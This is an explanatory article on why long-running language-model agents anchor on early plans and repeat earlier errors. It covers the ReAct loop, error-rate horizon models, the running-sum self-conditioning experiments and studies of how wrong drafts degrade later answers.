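# Anchoring on earlier context and repeating past errors in long-running language-model agents

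## How an agent's own output becomes its input

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out a task over many steps. The model itself only reads input and writes text that continues it, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Other software turns parts of that text into actions, such as running a command or opening a web page, and passes the results back to the model. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, calls this software the harness.

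The model has no memory of its own between steps, so the harness has to give it a record of the work so far, including the model's own plans, reasoning and mistakes. Two kinds of failure recur in long runs. An agent may keep following an early plan after results have contradicted it, or it may repeat the same sort of error. Much of the research on these failures is about how far the record itself causes them.

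### The agent loop

Most current agents run some version of a loop that Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) described in *ReAct*. The model writes a thought, which is a piece of reasoning about what to do next, and then an action. The harness carries out the action and returns an observation, meaning whatever the environment gives back: the contents of a file, a search result, an error message. Then the model writes its next thought. In the notation of Yao and colleagues, the action at step t depends on the context

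c_t = (o_1, a_1, …, o_{t−1}, a_{t−1}, o_t),

where each o is an observation and each a an action. Thoughts go into the context too. A thought changes nothing in the outside world, but the model reads it at every later step. By step 50 the context holds 49 earlier actions, good and bad alike.

OpenAI's Codex, a commercial coding agent, works in much the same way. Bolin (2026) explains in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* that after the model requests a tool, Codex appends the model's reasoning, the request and the tool's output to the previous input. It keeps the old input unchanged at the front so that the server can reuse computation from an earlier prompt with exactly the same beginning. When settings change mid-conversation, Codex adds a new message where possible and leaves the earlier one alone. It also has a tool for updating its plan, but a call to that tool is appended like any other,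 so the old plan remains in the input above the new one.

The exception is compaction. Every model can read and write only a limited amount in one call, so when a conversation passes a set length, Codex replaces the input with a shorter list of items that represents it. An early version used a summary that the model wrote. Compaction may remove an earlier mistake or keep it in condensed form.

The context is all the text a model reads before producing its next output, including the user's request and the instructions. The history is the part of the context that records the agent's earlier outputs, actions and observations. The meaning of "turn" varies between authors. In most of the experiments, a turn is one exchange in which the model receives input and answers or acts. Bolin uses the word for everything between a user's message and the agent's final reply, which may include hundreds of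 tool calls.

### A wrong assumption and a failing test

In an invented example, a shop in Berlin has a program that counts its orders per day, and some orders placed just after midnight appear under the previous date. The owner asks a coding agent to fix this. The order file stores times in UTC, which is one hour behind Berlin in winter and two in summer, but this information isn't in the request.

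1. The model writes a plan: the times in the file are Berlin times, so the fault must lie in the function that groups orders by day; rewrite that function, then run the tests.
2. It opens the function. The observation is the code.
3. It rewrites the comparison at midnight. The observation is a message that the file has been saved.
4. It runs the tests, and one fails. For an order stamped 23:30 on 3 March, the test expected 4 March and the program returned 3 March.

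This failure contradicts the plan. The test requires an order stamped 23:30 on 3 March to belong to 4 March. That makes sense if the stamps are in UTC, because the order then came in at 00:30 Berlin time on 4 March, but not if they are in Berlin time.

At turn 5 the model reads the request, its plan, the code, its edit and the failed test. It could drop the assumption and convert the times, or it could keep the assumption and go on looking for a fault in the grouping function. It might then move the end of the day from midnight to 23:00. That edit would make the test pass but would group some orders wrongly in summer, when an order stamped 22:30 already belongs to the next day in Berlin.

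*SemaClaw* (2026), a paper on building personal agents, describes the loop as a mechanism for self-correction, because an observation that contradicts the agent's expectation enters the next thought and can redirect the work. It does not always do so, and failures have been reported since the loop was introduced. Yao and colleagues show an agent in a text game, prompted to act without writing thoughts, that keeps trying to use a pepper shaker from a sink basin that does not contain one. Adding thoughts, as their own method does, did not eliminate the problem. When they sorted 50 failed question-answering runs of that method by hand, 47% fell under reasoning errors, a category that includes getting stuck repeating earlier thoughts and actions. The figure was 16% for the same model reasoning without any actions. The model, PaLM-540B, is long out of date, but the pattern remained for later researchers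 to explain.

### The constant-error baseline

Long tasks can fail for at least four reasons: a constant error rate that compounds, long-context degradation, self-conditioning and plan anchoring. Compounding can occur without any change in the model's behaviour, so it is the natural baseline for the others.

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p. Its chance of getting t steps right in a row is p multiplied by itself t times, or p^t. To find the length H that it completes with probability s, set p^H = s and take logarithms:

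H = ln(s) / ln(p).

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* and call H the horizon length. At even odds of success (s = 0.5), a model that gets 99% of steps right can complete about 69 steps, and one that gets 99.9% right can complete about 693. The two models would score almost the same on a test of single steps, but the second can do tasks ten times as long. When p is close to 1, H is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon length.

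The formula assumes that steps are independent, with the same p throughout, so an error at step 10 doesn't change the chance of an error at step 11. It also assumes that errors are never corrected, so a single error makes the task fail. Sinha and colleagues adopt both assumptions only for illustration, and real agents can violate either one. If the 99% model caught and repaired half of its errors, its effective error rate would fall to 0.5% and its horizon would rise from 69 steps to about 138. Dependence between steps can hurt performance if one error raises the chance of the next.

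Step accuracy and task success are different measures. Under the baseline, the 99% model is as accurate at turn 100 as at turn 1, but it has only a 37% chance of completing all 100 turns without an error. A falling success rate on longer tasks is therefore not evidence that the model gets worse as it works.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, asked whether real agents follow the baseline. He used results from METR, which measures AI systems by the length of task they can complete, based on the time a human needs. If an agent has a constant chance of failing per minute of human working time, the task length it completes 80% of the time should be about a third of the length it completes half the time (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.32). For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in that data, the two lengths were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter, which Ord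 considered close enough given the noise. He took the fit as a hint that long tasks consist of many parts, any of which can fail, and that agents of the time recovered poorly from mistakes.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the METR study by Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), found that the task length at which models succeed 80% of the time is four to six times shorter than the length at which they succeed 50% of the time. A constant failure rate predicts about three times shorter. As tasks get longer, success falls quickly at first and then more slowly, as if the risk of failure declined during a task. Ord withdrew his constant-rate hypothesis in 2026 and concluded that the risk does decline.

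That conclusion may not follow either, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces a curve of the same shape (Zhao, 2026, *Within-task hazards of AI agents*). Suppose an agent fails 1% of the time per minute on half of the tasks and 10% on the other half. In the pooled results, the failure rate is 5.5% in the first minute and about 1% by the sixtieth, because nearly all the successes at that length come from the easy tasks, even though the rate within each task stays constant. Zhao also proves that, for the kind of curve METR fits, no amount of data on single runs can rule out a risk that rises within each task.

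Repeated runs of the same task are more informative because they show how much of the pattern comes from differences between tasks. Zhao analysed the repeated runs in METR's public data and found no clear evidence of a falling risk for any model. For the five most capable models in METR's older data release, the estimates pointed to a rising risk. But the calculation assumes that runs of a task are independent given its difficulty, and in the newer release the result disappears when only tasks with lengths from timed human attempts are counted. A rising risk could also mean only that tasks get harder for agents faster than they get longer for humans. Learning whether accuracy changes within a task requires scoring the individual turns.

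### What could change accuracy along the way

Long-context degradation is a loss of accuracy as the context grows, even when everything in it is correct. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, isolated it by placing a problem at the start of the input, the question at the end, and filler in between. They separately tested whether the model could still find the problem by asking it to recite the text word for word. With 30,000 tokens of input, Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly, yet its accuracy in answering them dropped by 24.2%. Accuracy also fell when the filler was blank space, so distraction by irrelevant content cannot fully explain the loss. The effect varied by model and task. With 30,000 tokens of blank space, GPT-4o lost 7 points on school mathematics and nothing on adding up variables,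 while a Gemini model gained 6 points on the mathematics. Most of the models date from 2024, so the losses may be larger or smaller in current ones.

Chen and colleagues stress that a task of many steps can run in a short context if the harness summarises or discards old material. Degradation of this kind depends on how much the model has to read, so it should ease after compaction even though the task has grown longer.

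Self-conditioning is a rise in a model's error rate caused by its own earlier errors in the context. The effect depends on the content of the history, with length held fixed. In the shop example, a context with three faulty edits should make the next edit worse than a context of the same length with three correct ones. One proposed explanation is that training to predict likely text teaches a model to continue patterns in its context, including patterns of mistakes.

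Plan anchoring means keeping to an earlier plan or assumption after observations that should have changed it. The word "anchoring" comes from psychology, where *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) used it for estimates that stay too close to a starting value. In one experiment, people were given a number by a wheel of fortune and then asked what percentage of the United Nations' member states were African. The median answer was 25 among people given the number 10, and 45 among those given 65. Applied to language models, the word describes similar behaviour, which may have a different cause.

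One false assumption is enough to cause anchoring, and every edit that follows from it may be competent code. This makes anchoring hard to measure. Sinha and colleagues score a turn as correct if the model updates the previous state correctly, even when that state was already wrong, so an agent that faithfully carries out a mistaken plan scores well. The predictions for anchoring below therefore count a step as wrong if it fails to serve the actual task.

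Each row gives the prediction for one cause acting alone, with tasks of equal difficulty at every turn.

| Cause | Late-turn accuracy, error-free history | Late-turn accuracy, history of the same length with errors |
|---|---|---|
| Constant error rate | Same as at turn 1 | Same as at turn 1 |
| Long-context degradation | Lower than at turn 1, by an amount that grows with the context | Lower by the same amount as with an error-free history |
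| Self-conditioning | Same as at turn 1 | Lower, by an amount that grows with the share of errors |
| Plan anchoring | Same as at turn 1 | If the error is a false assumption in the plan, lower on steps that depend on it, even after a contrary observation; unchanged on other steps |

In an ordinary run, it is hard to tell which cause produced an error. If the agent in Berlin makes a fourth bad edit to the grouping function, it may have been unlucky again, the context may have grown too long, the three earlier bad edits may have made a fourth more likely, or the agent may still be treating the times as local. The log looks the same in each case. To separate these causes, an experimenter has to rewrite the history while keeping its length fixed. Sinha and colleagues did this with a running sum, a task simple enough to score at every turn.

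## Measuring the effect of past errors with a running sum

### The task

In the running-sum task, Sinha and colleagues give a model a dictionary of 100 common five-letter English words, each with a whole number from −99 to 99. At every turn, the model receives one word and must look up its number, add it to a running total that starts at 0, and answer with the new total. If "alarm" is worth 88, "coach" −31 and "doubt" −64, the correct answers to these words in order are 88, 57 and −7. The model needs only the previous total and the new word to work out its next answer. In the main experiment, it may write only the total, so it cannot write out intermediate steps.

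The task isolates execution, by which the authors mean carrying out a plan as opposed to making one. They compare the task with booking a flight. An agent has to decide what to check about each flight, know how to apply a discount or judge a baggage allowance, and then get through all the options without making a mistake. If it books the wrong flight, the fault may lie in the planning, the knowledge or the execution. In the running sum, the words are the plan and the dictionary contains all the knowledge needed, so the model only has to look up numbers and add them repeatedly.

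The study first appeared in September 2025, and the machine-learning conference ICLR accepted it for 2026. It tests Qwen3 models with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and Gemma3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion. Each model worked through the same 100 sequences of words. All except the two smallest got the first turn right every time. But the task accuracy of the best model, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns, so more than half of its runs contained a mistake by then. The trends were much the same at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely next token, so random sampling does not explain the errors.

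An answer also counted as wrong if it broke the required format, so some errors had nothing to do with arithmetic. The reported share of these format failures was around 10%. It was higher for Qwen3-8B because the model tended to write out the whole sum, such as 39 + 51 = 90, instead of just the total.

Accuracy stayed nearly perfect over many turns when the models did only lookup or only addition. When they received each number directly and only had to add it to their own last total, accuracy fell slowly, though much less than in the full task. The paper concludes that the difficulty comes from keeping a total up to date while also looking up numbers.

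### Turn accuracy and task accuracy

Task accuracy at turn t is the share of runs with no mistake up to and including that turn, so it never rises as t increases. Turn accuracy at turn t is the share of runs in which the update at that turn is correct, regardless of whether the previous total was right. Suppose a model's only mistake in a 100-turn run is at turn 10. It has failed the task from turn 10 onwards, but 99 of its 100 updates are correct.

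The 15-turn result is about task accuracy, and a constant error rate could produce it. A model that gets 95.5% of turns right has about a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake (0.955^15 ≈ 0.50). The perfect scores at turn 1 are only weak evidence against a constant error rate, because the sum starts at 0 and the first turn therefore requires only the lookup.

Turn accuracy is more informative here. It fell steadily as the runs went on, which a constant error rate cannot explain. Some models did very well for the first 100 turns, but their turn accuracy also fell when the task was longer.

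### Changing the errors and keeping the length

To separate the effect of past mistakes from that of a longer context, Sinha and colleagues used error injection, which means replacing part of a history with chosen wrong outputs. The test works like this:

1. Choose a late turn to score, such as turn 100, and keep it the same throughout.
2. Replace the model's answers at the earlier turns with artificial ones in the same format, making a chosen share of them wrong.
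3. Let the model answer turn 100, and score that answer.
4. Repeat the test with different shares of wrong answers, including a history with none.

The error-free history shows how much accuracy the model loses by turn 100 without past errors, and the authors attribute that loss to context length. Any further loss after a faulty history cannot come from length, because both histories have the same number of turns and almost the same number of tokens.

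Sinha and colleagues found that accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at turn 1 after an error-free history, and that it fell further as they raised the share of wrong answers in the history. They chose the errors themselves, so a hard stretch of words cannot have caused both the earlier mistakes and the later ones. On this task, then, wrong answers in the history cause more wrong answers. Some very large models were almost perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history but still got worse after a faulty one. Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on did not lose accuracy after a faulty history.

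The comparison between turn 1 and turn 100 varies the difficulty of the arithmetic as well as the length of the context. Random values in this range have a standard deviation of about 57, so the total after 100 turns is typically several hundred away from zero. The model then has to add a two-digit number to a three-digit one, whereas at turn 1 it only adds a number to 0. Some of the loss that the authors attribute to context length may therefore come from harder arithmetic. This doesn't affect the comparison between histories as long as the wrong totals are about as large as the right ones.

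The injected errors stood where the model's answers would normally be, though the model had not produced them. The experiment shows that wrong answers in those places do harm, but it does not test whether they would do less harm if the conversation attributed them to someone else.

### Whether 17 or 20 is the right answer

Suppose the true total is 12, the injected answer is 15, and the next word is worth 5. A model that continues from 15 will answer 20, while one that correctly adds up all the words again will answer 17.

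Under the authors' definition of turn accuracy, 20 is right and 17 is wrong, because going from 15 to 17 adds 2 instead of 5. But they prompt the model to give the running sum "OF ALL TURNS", which is 17. A model that corrected the earlier mistake would therefore be marked wrong for following the prompt.

One detail in the appendix fits this definition poorly. Sinha and colleagues write that they chose a wide range of values partly so that a model with a wrong total would be unlikely to return to the correct one by accident. Under the definition, an accidental return would count as a wrong update anyway, so this concern makes most sense if the scoring compares answers with the true total. The appendix does not describe the scoring step, so the definition remains the best guide to what they did.

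Scoring against the true total would have made the main result hard to interpret. A model that added perfectly but started from a wrong answer at turn 99 would also be wrong at turn 100. With half of the earlier answers wrong, its score would drop to around 50%, even though its adding had not got any worse. The graph would slope downwards just as it does under self-conditioning, so it would provide very little evidence about whether past errors cause new ones.

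Scoring the update avoids this problem but counts genuine corrections as errors. This probably has little effect for models that answer directly, because to reach 17 the model would have to add up the earlier values in one go, without writing anything down. Sinha and colleagues found that even the larger models they tested failed when they had to add the values of just two words in a single turn without working. A full recount at turn 100 would involve 100 values, so probably few of the wrong answers were successful recounts.

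The results also depend on how the authors built the wrong answers, and they do not explain this. There are at least two ways to build them. The error can carry forward into all later totals, or it can affect only one answer, after which the history returns to the true total. The table continues the example with a third word worth −8.

| Turn | Value of the word | True total | History with the error carried forward | History with one isolated error |
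|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 15 | 15 |
| 2 | 5 | 17 | 20 | 17 |
| 3 | −8 | 9 | 12 | 9 |

When the error is carried forward, all three totals are wrong, but only the update at turn 1 is incorrect. An isolated error produces one wrong total but two incorrect updates, because the history jumps from 15 to 17 at turn 2. Two histories with 25% of answers wrong could therefore contain quite different numbers of addition errors. A history with isolated errors also includes returns to the true total, which might make the correct continuation less obvious to the model. The finding that accuracy falls as errors increase still holds, but it is hard to say how much harm a given number of errors does.

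### After the first error

The first error in a run always follows an error-free history. This is true by definition, but it limits what self-conditioning can explain. Let h_i be the chance of an error at turn i when all earlier answers were right. Task accuracy at turn t is then

(1 − h_1) × (1 − h_2) × … × (1 − h_t).

Every factor describes a model with no mistakes in its context, so self-conditioning cannot change any of them or make the first error come sooner. It therefore cannot explain why Qwen3-32B falls below 50% task accuracy within 15 turns, or why its horizon length is short when one mistake counts as failure. Long-context degradation, harder sums or a constant error rate could contribute to these results.

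Self-conditioning can affect only the turns after the first error. Consider two hypothetical models that each have a 2% chance of error per turn while their history is clean. The first model stays at 2% after an error, while the second rises to 10% after its first error and remains there. Over 50 turns, they compare as follows.

| Measure | Always 2% | 2%, then 10% after the first error |
|---|---|---|
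| Chance of no errors in 50 turns | 36% | 36% |
| Turn accuracy at turn 50 | 98% | 93% |
| Average number of errors | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| Chance of at most two errors | 92% | 56% |

The two models succeed equally often when one mistake ruins the task, but when two mistakes are allowed, the first succeeds 92% of the time and the second only 56%. A benchmark that stops each run at its first error would not show this difference.

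Many agent tasks tolerate errors. In the shop example, the failed test at turn 4 does no lasting damage because the agent can undo its edit and try again, but the faulty edit is still in its context when it does. If self-conditioning affects coding the way it affects addition, the repair is more likely to go wrong than the original edit was. Each failed repair then adds another error to the history and makes recovery, meaning reaching the goal despite an earlier mistake, harder. By contrast, a payment sent to the wrong account may be impossible to reverse. In tasks like that, the chance of a first error matters most, and self-conditioning does not affect it.

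Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of task accuracy does not account for self-correction. They suggest that self-correction could help on tasks where mistakes are acceptable and easy to undo, but they got mixed results when they prompted the model to check its earlier total.

### How far the running sum generalises

The task repeats a single action many times, whereas a real agent chooses among many actions, some much harder than others. Sinha and colleagues say that self-conditioning should also be studied with varied actions. The repetition may well make the effect stronger. By turn 100 the model has read 99 examples of the same operation, and if many are wrong, they form an unusually consistent pattern. A coding agent's history contains file listings, edits, test results and searches, with mistakes of very different kinds.

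The authors also note that their findings describe particular trained models and don't follow from the transformer architecture itself, and that training on the task might change them. They consider good performance on the running sum necessary for long real tasks but not sufficient. They also looked for similar behaviour in annotated failures of real agents, where judging whether each step was correct is partly subjective. The running sum avoids this problem because every answer has a definite value.

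### A counter that holds

Some numbers that a model carries forward stay correct for longer. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, gave Qwen3-8B a ledger of 400 records, one per message, with reasoning switched off. For each record, the model had to write the number of records so far, the record's code in capital letters, the sum of two numbers, and an exact copy of a random string. If the code had appeared before, it had to report a duplicate instead. The model's answers went into its history whether right or wrong.

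Serval ran 20 such sequences on each of two machines, for a total of 8,000 steps per machine. The counter was never wrong on either machine, although on the first, the model got the sum or the code wrong in 53 of 7,560 steps. At this low error rate, mistakes in other parts of the history did not lead to errors in the counter.

This is compatible with the running-sum result, because the sum requires a lookup and a two-digit addition at every turn, while the counter only requires adding 1. Serval calls the counter task trivial and notes that a model could get it right by continuing an obvious pattern. Since no counter errors occurred, these runs could not show what happens after an error.

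To find out, Serval replaced the count in the model's answer with a number 10 too high at the first suitable step from step 100 onwards, then let the run continue to step 200. In all 20 runs, the model's count was still exactly 10 too high when he checked the answers 16 to 20 steps later.

Serval compares each answer with the true count, so all of those later answers count as wrong, but they count as correct under Sinha and colleagues' turn accuracy because the model adds 1 each time. The experiment shows that an error persists, not that it makes new errors more likely. Serval concedes that this persistence may not even be a failure by the model, because the model was instructed to carry the previous value forward.

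In a second version, Serval put a reminder of the true count before each message after the injection. All 20 runs returned to the true count within two steps. The model could use the true count when reminded of it, but it did not recount the records on its own.

The counter could also fail without a past error. When Serval inserted a block of irrelevant prose and made-up codes before each record, the count went wrong in all 20 runs on both machines. On one of them, 5,072 of 8,000 answers contained a wrong count, although the chance of a first counting error was only about 0.7% per step. Once the count was off, it rarely recovered, so a few slips produced thousands of wrong answers. The same block had no clear effect on the codes and sums.

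A useful list of the codes seen so far also broke the counter in all 20 runs, though it seemed to help the model recognise duplicates. In an early draft, Serval concluded from the difference between the two blocks that their content mattered. He withdrew this conclusion after a follow-up in which irrelevant codes, laid out exactly like the useful list, broke the counter about as often and as early. The follow-up was not conclusive either, so it remains unclear which feature of the added text causes the first error.

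Reminders also helped against this disruption when they came at every step. In 200-step runs with the irrelevant block, the counter failed in 15 of 20 runs without reminders and in none with them. With neutral text of the same length instead, it failed in 19. A single reminder after the first error was much less reliable. Of the 15 runs that had an error, 5 never returned to the true count and 8 returned to it for at least five steps, though 4 of those 8 later went wrong again. The reminders came from a program with access to the correct count, which a real agent would have to get from a trusted source.

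Serval's duplicate task offers a rough check on the error-free comparison of Sinha and colleagues. On the first machine, the chance of a first mistake in recognising duplicates rose from 0.19% per step in the first 200 steps to 1.1% afterwards. Earlier mistakes of other kinds might have caused this rise, so Serval looked only at steps where the model had not yet made any kind of error. The rate still rose, from 3 errors in 2,682 steps to 5 in 385 on one machine, and from 2 in 2,612 to 5 in 414 on the other.

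Past errors cannot explain that rise. Part of it probably comes from the design, because some of the late duplicates repeat a code from 150 or 300 steps earlier, which cannot happen near the start. There are also only five late errors per machine, and Serval chose this analysis after seeing the data.

The counter result is narrow. It comes only from compressed Qwen3 models that run on modest hardware, and the records are in French. The 4-billion-parameter model lost count in 14 of 20 runs even without added text. Serval warns against extending the result to arithmetic, where Sinha and colleagues found the opposite.

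## Failed attempts that shape the next attempt

In the running sum, every turn brought a new word, so the past errors belonged to earlier steps. Agents also retry steps they got wrong, as in the shop example after the failed test. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested retries on single problems and found that having a failed attempt in the context usually makes the next one worse, even though it might have helped by ruling something out. They use the term "contextual drag" for the way a failed attempt in the context makes similar errors more likely in a new attempt at the same problem.

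### One or two wrong drafts

The study covers 11 reasoning models, which write extended reasoning before they answer. Three are proprietary (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro) and eight have public weights. The eight tasks include problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME and HMMT mathematics contests and two sets of multiple-choice questions, GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) and MMLU-Redux (general knowledge). The other two tasks are CRUXEval-I, in which the model has to work out which input makes a short program produce a given output, and the Game of 24, an arithmetic puzzle. The study tested the proprietary models only on the contest problems because of the cost.

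The test works like this:

1. The eight open models attempt each task without any draft. The three best on that task supply the drafts.
2. The authors keep only the questions on which these three models produced at least two right and two wrong answers.
3. Each model answers each of these questions 16 times without a draft.
4. It then answers 16 more times with one wrong draft in the prompt, and 16 times with two. The prompt tells it to check each draft step by step, stop at the first fatal error, declare the draft correct or incorrect, and write a full solution. It may reuse sound ideas from the draft.

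The table gives some of the strongest and weakest cases, as percentages of correct answers.

| Model | Task | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | AIME 2024 | 51.88 | 17.50 | 21.25 |
| Qwen3-32B | Game of 24 | 78.48 | 43.40 | 25.47 |
| Nemotron-32B | MMLU-Redux | 67.25 | 32.74 | 20.09 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | CRUXEval-I | 89.23 | 81.02 | 77.89 |
| GPT-5 | AIME 2024 | 88.75 | 88.13 | 86.25 |
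| Qwen3-8B | HMMT 2024 | 21.88 | 22.27 | 26.95 |

The abstract gives the losses as 10–20%, meaning percentage points. That range fits most of the open models on contest problems, but many of the losses on other tasks are larger. GPT-OSS-20B lost two thirds of its starting accuracy on AIME 2024.

With one draft, GPT-5 got one fewer answer right out of 160 on the same problems. Its largest loss from one draft was about 6 points, on HMMT 2025, and neither Gemini model lost more than 5 points on any contest. All three models date from 2025.

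A second wrong draft usually did further harm on tasks other than mathematics contests, but often made little difference on contest problems. Sampling more answers did not eliminate the harm. For GPT-OSS-20B on AIME 2024, one wrong draft lowered the chance that at least one of five answers was right from 83% to 40%.

In the running-sum task, a faulty history did not harm Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on, but Qwen3-32B, also with reasoning, lost 24 points on AIME 2024 when given a wrong draft. One difference is that a wrong draft contains a complete and plausible answer to the question the model has to solve.

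### What else changes along with the draft

The choice of questions probably makes the average losses larger than they would be on the full benchmarks. Only 10 of the 30 problems in AIME 2024 qualified, and 569 of 2,629 in MMLU-Redux. If wrong drafts did no harm on the other 20 AIME problems, the 34-point loss of GPT-OSS-20B would shrink to about 11 points over the whole exam. Cheng and colleagues chose hard but solvable questions because a second attempt is worth making on them. But with only 10 AIME problems, each counts for 10 points of accuracy, so the measured loss depends heavily on which ones qualified.

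The drafts often came from another model. GPT-OSS-20B was never among the top three, so in these tests it always read other models' mistakes. So did the proprietary models, which may have found weaker models' errors easy to spot. The results therefore apply to a system in which one model takes over another's work at least as well as to an agent that rereads its own.

A larger problem is that the prompt with a draft also tells the model to check it, an instruction missing from the prompt without a draft. With one wrong draft, GPT-OSS-20B scored 17.50% on AIME 2024 when told to check it and 41.25% when not. Removing the instruction therefore eliminated more than two thirds of the model's loss in accuracy, even though the prompt still contained the same wrong draft. The model also did better without the instruction on six of the other seven tasks. The authors note that checking makes responses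 longer, which can itself reduce accuracy.

The instruction to check the draft doesn't hurt every model. Nemotron-32B scored 49.43% on GPQA-Diamond with the instruction and 39.44% without it. Both scores are well below the 66.81% the model reached when it had no draft.

Tests with correct drafts help separate the effect of the instruction from the effect of the error. GPT-OSS-20B scored 73.12% on AIME 2024 when told to check a correct draft, so the instruction alone does not ruin its answers, and the content of the draft matters a great deal. However, a correct draft also contains the answer. A better control would keep the instruction and the length but use a text with neither the right answer nor a tempting wrong one, such as a draft for a different problem. *Weak-to-Strong Elicitation via Mismatched Wrong Drafts* (2026), a study of training, uses drafts for different problems and describes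 wrong drafts of the same problem as an "anchoring trap".

### How closely the new answer resembles the old one

A model with a lower score might be making different mistakes rather than repeating the draft's, so Cheng and colleagues measured resemblance to the draft in the Game of 24. The player must make 24 from four whole numbers between 1 and 13, using each once, with addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and brackets.

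Take the numbers 2, 4, 5 and 8, and suppose the wrong draft is (4 × 5) − (8 ÷ 2), which equals 16. As a tree, with numbers at the ends and operations where branches meet, it looks like this:

```
        −
      /   \
     ×     ÷
    / \   / \
   4   5 8   2
```

The tree edit distance between two answers is the smallest number of changes that turns one answer's tree into the other's. Each change inserts, deletes or relabels one node. The table gives the distance from the draft to each of three possible new answers, with the order of branches fixed.

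| New answer | Value | Distance from the draft |
|---|---|---|
| (4 × 5) + (8 ÷ 2) | 24 | 1 |
| (4 × 5) + (8 − 2) | 26 | 2 |
| ((5 − 4) + 2) × 8 | 24 | 7 |

The first answer only relabels the minus at the top as a plus. The third answer requires three relabellings, two deletions and two insertions because it solves the puzzle differently.

Across models, a model's answers were closer on average to a wrong draft when it had read the draft than when it had not. The same pattern appeared when models read two drafts and distance was measured to the nearer one. It also remained when the prompt no longer gave permission to reuse sound ideas, so the models were not just following that part of the prompt.

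Distance does not measure correctness, and in the example the nearest answer is right. The measure also covers only the final expressions, so the paper's conclusion that models follow the draft's faulty reasoning goes somewhat beyond its data. Still, the comparison makes it less likely that the draft does harm only by making the prompt longer or busier, because then there would be no obvious reason for the new answers to resemble it.

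### Labelling the draft as wrong

The models may have failed only because they did not notice the error. This was tested by telling them about it in a new prompt, which repeated the word "INCORRECT" in capitals, filled in the verdict, and warned the model not to copy the final answer.

The label left GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy on AIME 2024 unchanged at 17.5%. GPT-OSS-120B did worse with the label than without it on all four contest sets. The Nemotron and Qwen3 models, however, recovered part of their loss on nearly every task. Nemotron-32B rose from 67.5% to 76.9% on AIME 2024, compared with 83.8% without a draft. The label did help GPT-OSS-20B on the Game of 24, raising its score from 41.6% to 74.4%, close to the 78.3% it scored without a draft.

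The paper's claim that a label does not reliably remove the effect is correct, but a label often removes much of it. The labelled prompt kept the instruction to check the draft, which may explain why the GPT-OSS models gained so little on contest problems.

On MMLU-Redux, five of the six models scored higher with a labelled wrong draft than with no draft. Cheng and colleagues suggest this is because the task depends more on knowledge than on reasoning. Another possible reason is that the questions are multiple-choice, so a label that marks one answer as wrong leaves fewer options.

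Another analysis covered only the runs without a label in which the model itself had correctly declared the draft wrong. In these runs, GPT-OSS-20B scored 28.5% on AIME 2024, far below its 51.9% without a draft, but Nemotron-7B scored 76.0%, above its 67.5% without one. On the Game of 24, new answers generally stayed closer to the draft even when the model had correctly judged it wrong.

As the authors point out, this comparison selects runs after the fact. That probably favours the model, because a model is more likely to reject a wrong draft when it understands the problem or has already found the right answer by another route. This could explain why Nemotron-7B did better than without a draft. GPT-OSS-20B did badly despite this likely advantage, which makes its result more striking.

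### Refinement that lowers accuracy

Many systems prompt a model to improve its answer several times. In a test of such a loop, GPT-OSS-20B first answered without a draft, and each answer then became the draft for the next attempt. Unlike in the main test, the drafts were the model's own, and some were correct.

Averaged over 16 such sequences, accuracy gradually declined. When the model instead answered independently several times, the accuracy of its most common answer rose with the number of answers. Earlier work had found similar declines in models without extended reasoning. Cheng and colleagues chose GPT-OSS-20B for this test because wrong drafts hurt it most, so the decline shows what can happen but may not be typical.

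A rough calculation shows how accuracy can fall even though correct drafts help. Let c be the chance of a right answer after a correct draft, and w the chance after a wrong one. If a_n is the share of right answers in round n, then

a_{n+1} = c × a_n + w × (1 − a_n),

which settles at w / (1 − c + w). For GPT-OSS-20B on AIME 2024, c was 0.731 and w was 0.175. Starting from 51.9%, the formula gives 46.4% after one revision and 43.3% after two, and levels off near 39%. The model keeps most of its correct answers but repairs too few of its wrong ones.

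The formula assumes that all problems are equally hard and that the model's own drafts affect it as much as other models' drafts did. Neither assumption is likely to be exactly true, but the formula is still useful because it implies that repeated revision helps only if accuracy settles above that of a first attempt.

### Cleaning the draft or training a fresh start

The first remedy changes the draft before the model uses it. In one version, the model rewrites the draft to fix its mistakes and then solves the problem with the rewritten draft in the context. In the other, the model plans a strategy without seeing the draft, picks out the parts of the draft that are correct and fit the strategy, and solves the problem with those parts.

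The final step in both versions leaves out the instruction to check the draft, so the fair comparison is with the fourth column, where the draft is wrong and that instruction is also missing.

| Model and task | No draft | Wrong draft, told to check | Wrong draft, not told to check | Rewritten draft | Filtered draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, AIME 2024 | 51.88 | 17.50 | 41.25 | 52.50 | 53.12 |
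| GPT-OSS-20B, HMMT 2025 | 58.63 | 20.54 | 42.26 | 62.20 | 45.83 |
| Nemotron-32B, GPQA-Diamond | 66.81 | 49.43 | 39.44 | 48.15 | 68.47 |
| Qwen3-32B, GPQA-Diamond | 57.62 | 34.19 | 22.68 | 27.04 | 58.38 |
| Qwen3-32B, CRUXEval-I | 75.83 | 54.89 | 53.96 | 65.36 | 62.90 |

Filtering fully restored accuracy in some cases, including both GPQA-Diamond results, where rewriting did little. The authors suggest that the wrong draft also influences the model while it rewrites. On HMMT 2025, rewriting helped more than filtering, which raised GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy by less than 4 points compared with a wrong draft and no checking instruction.

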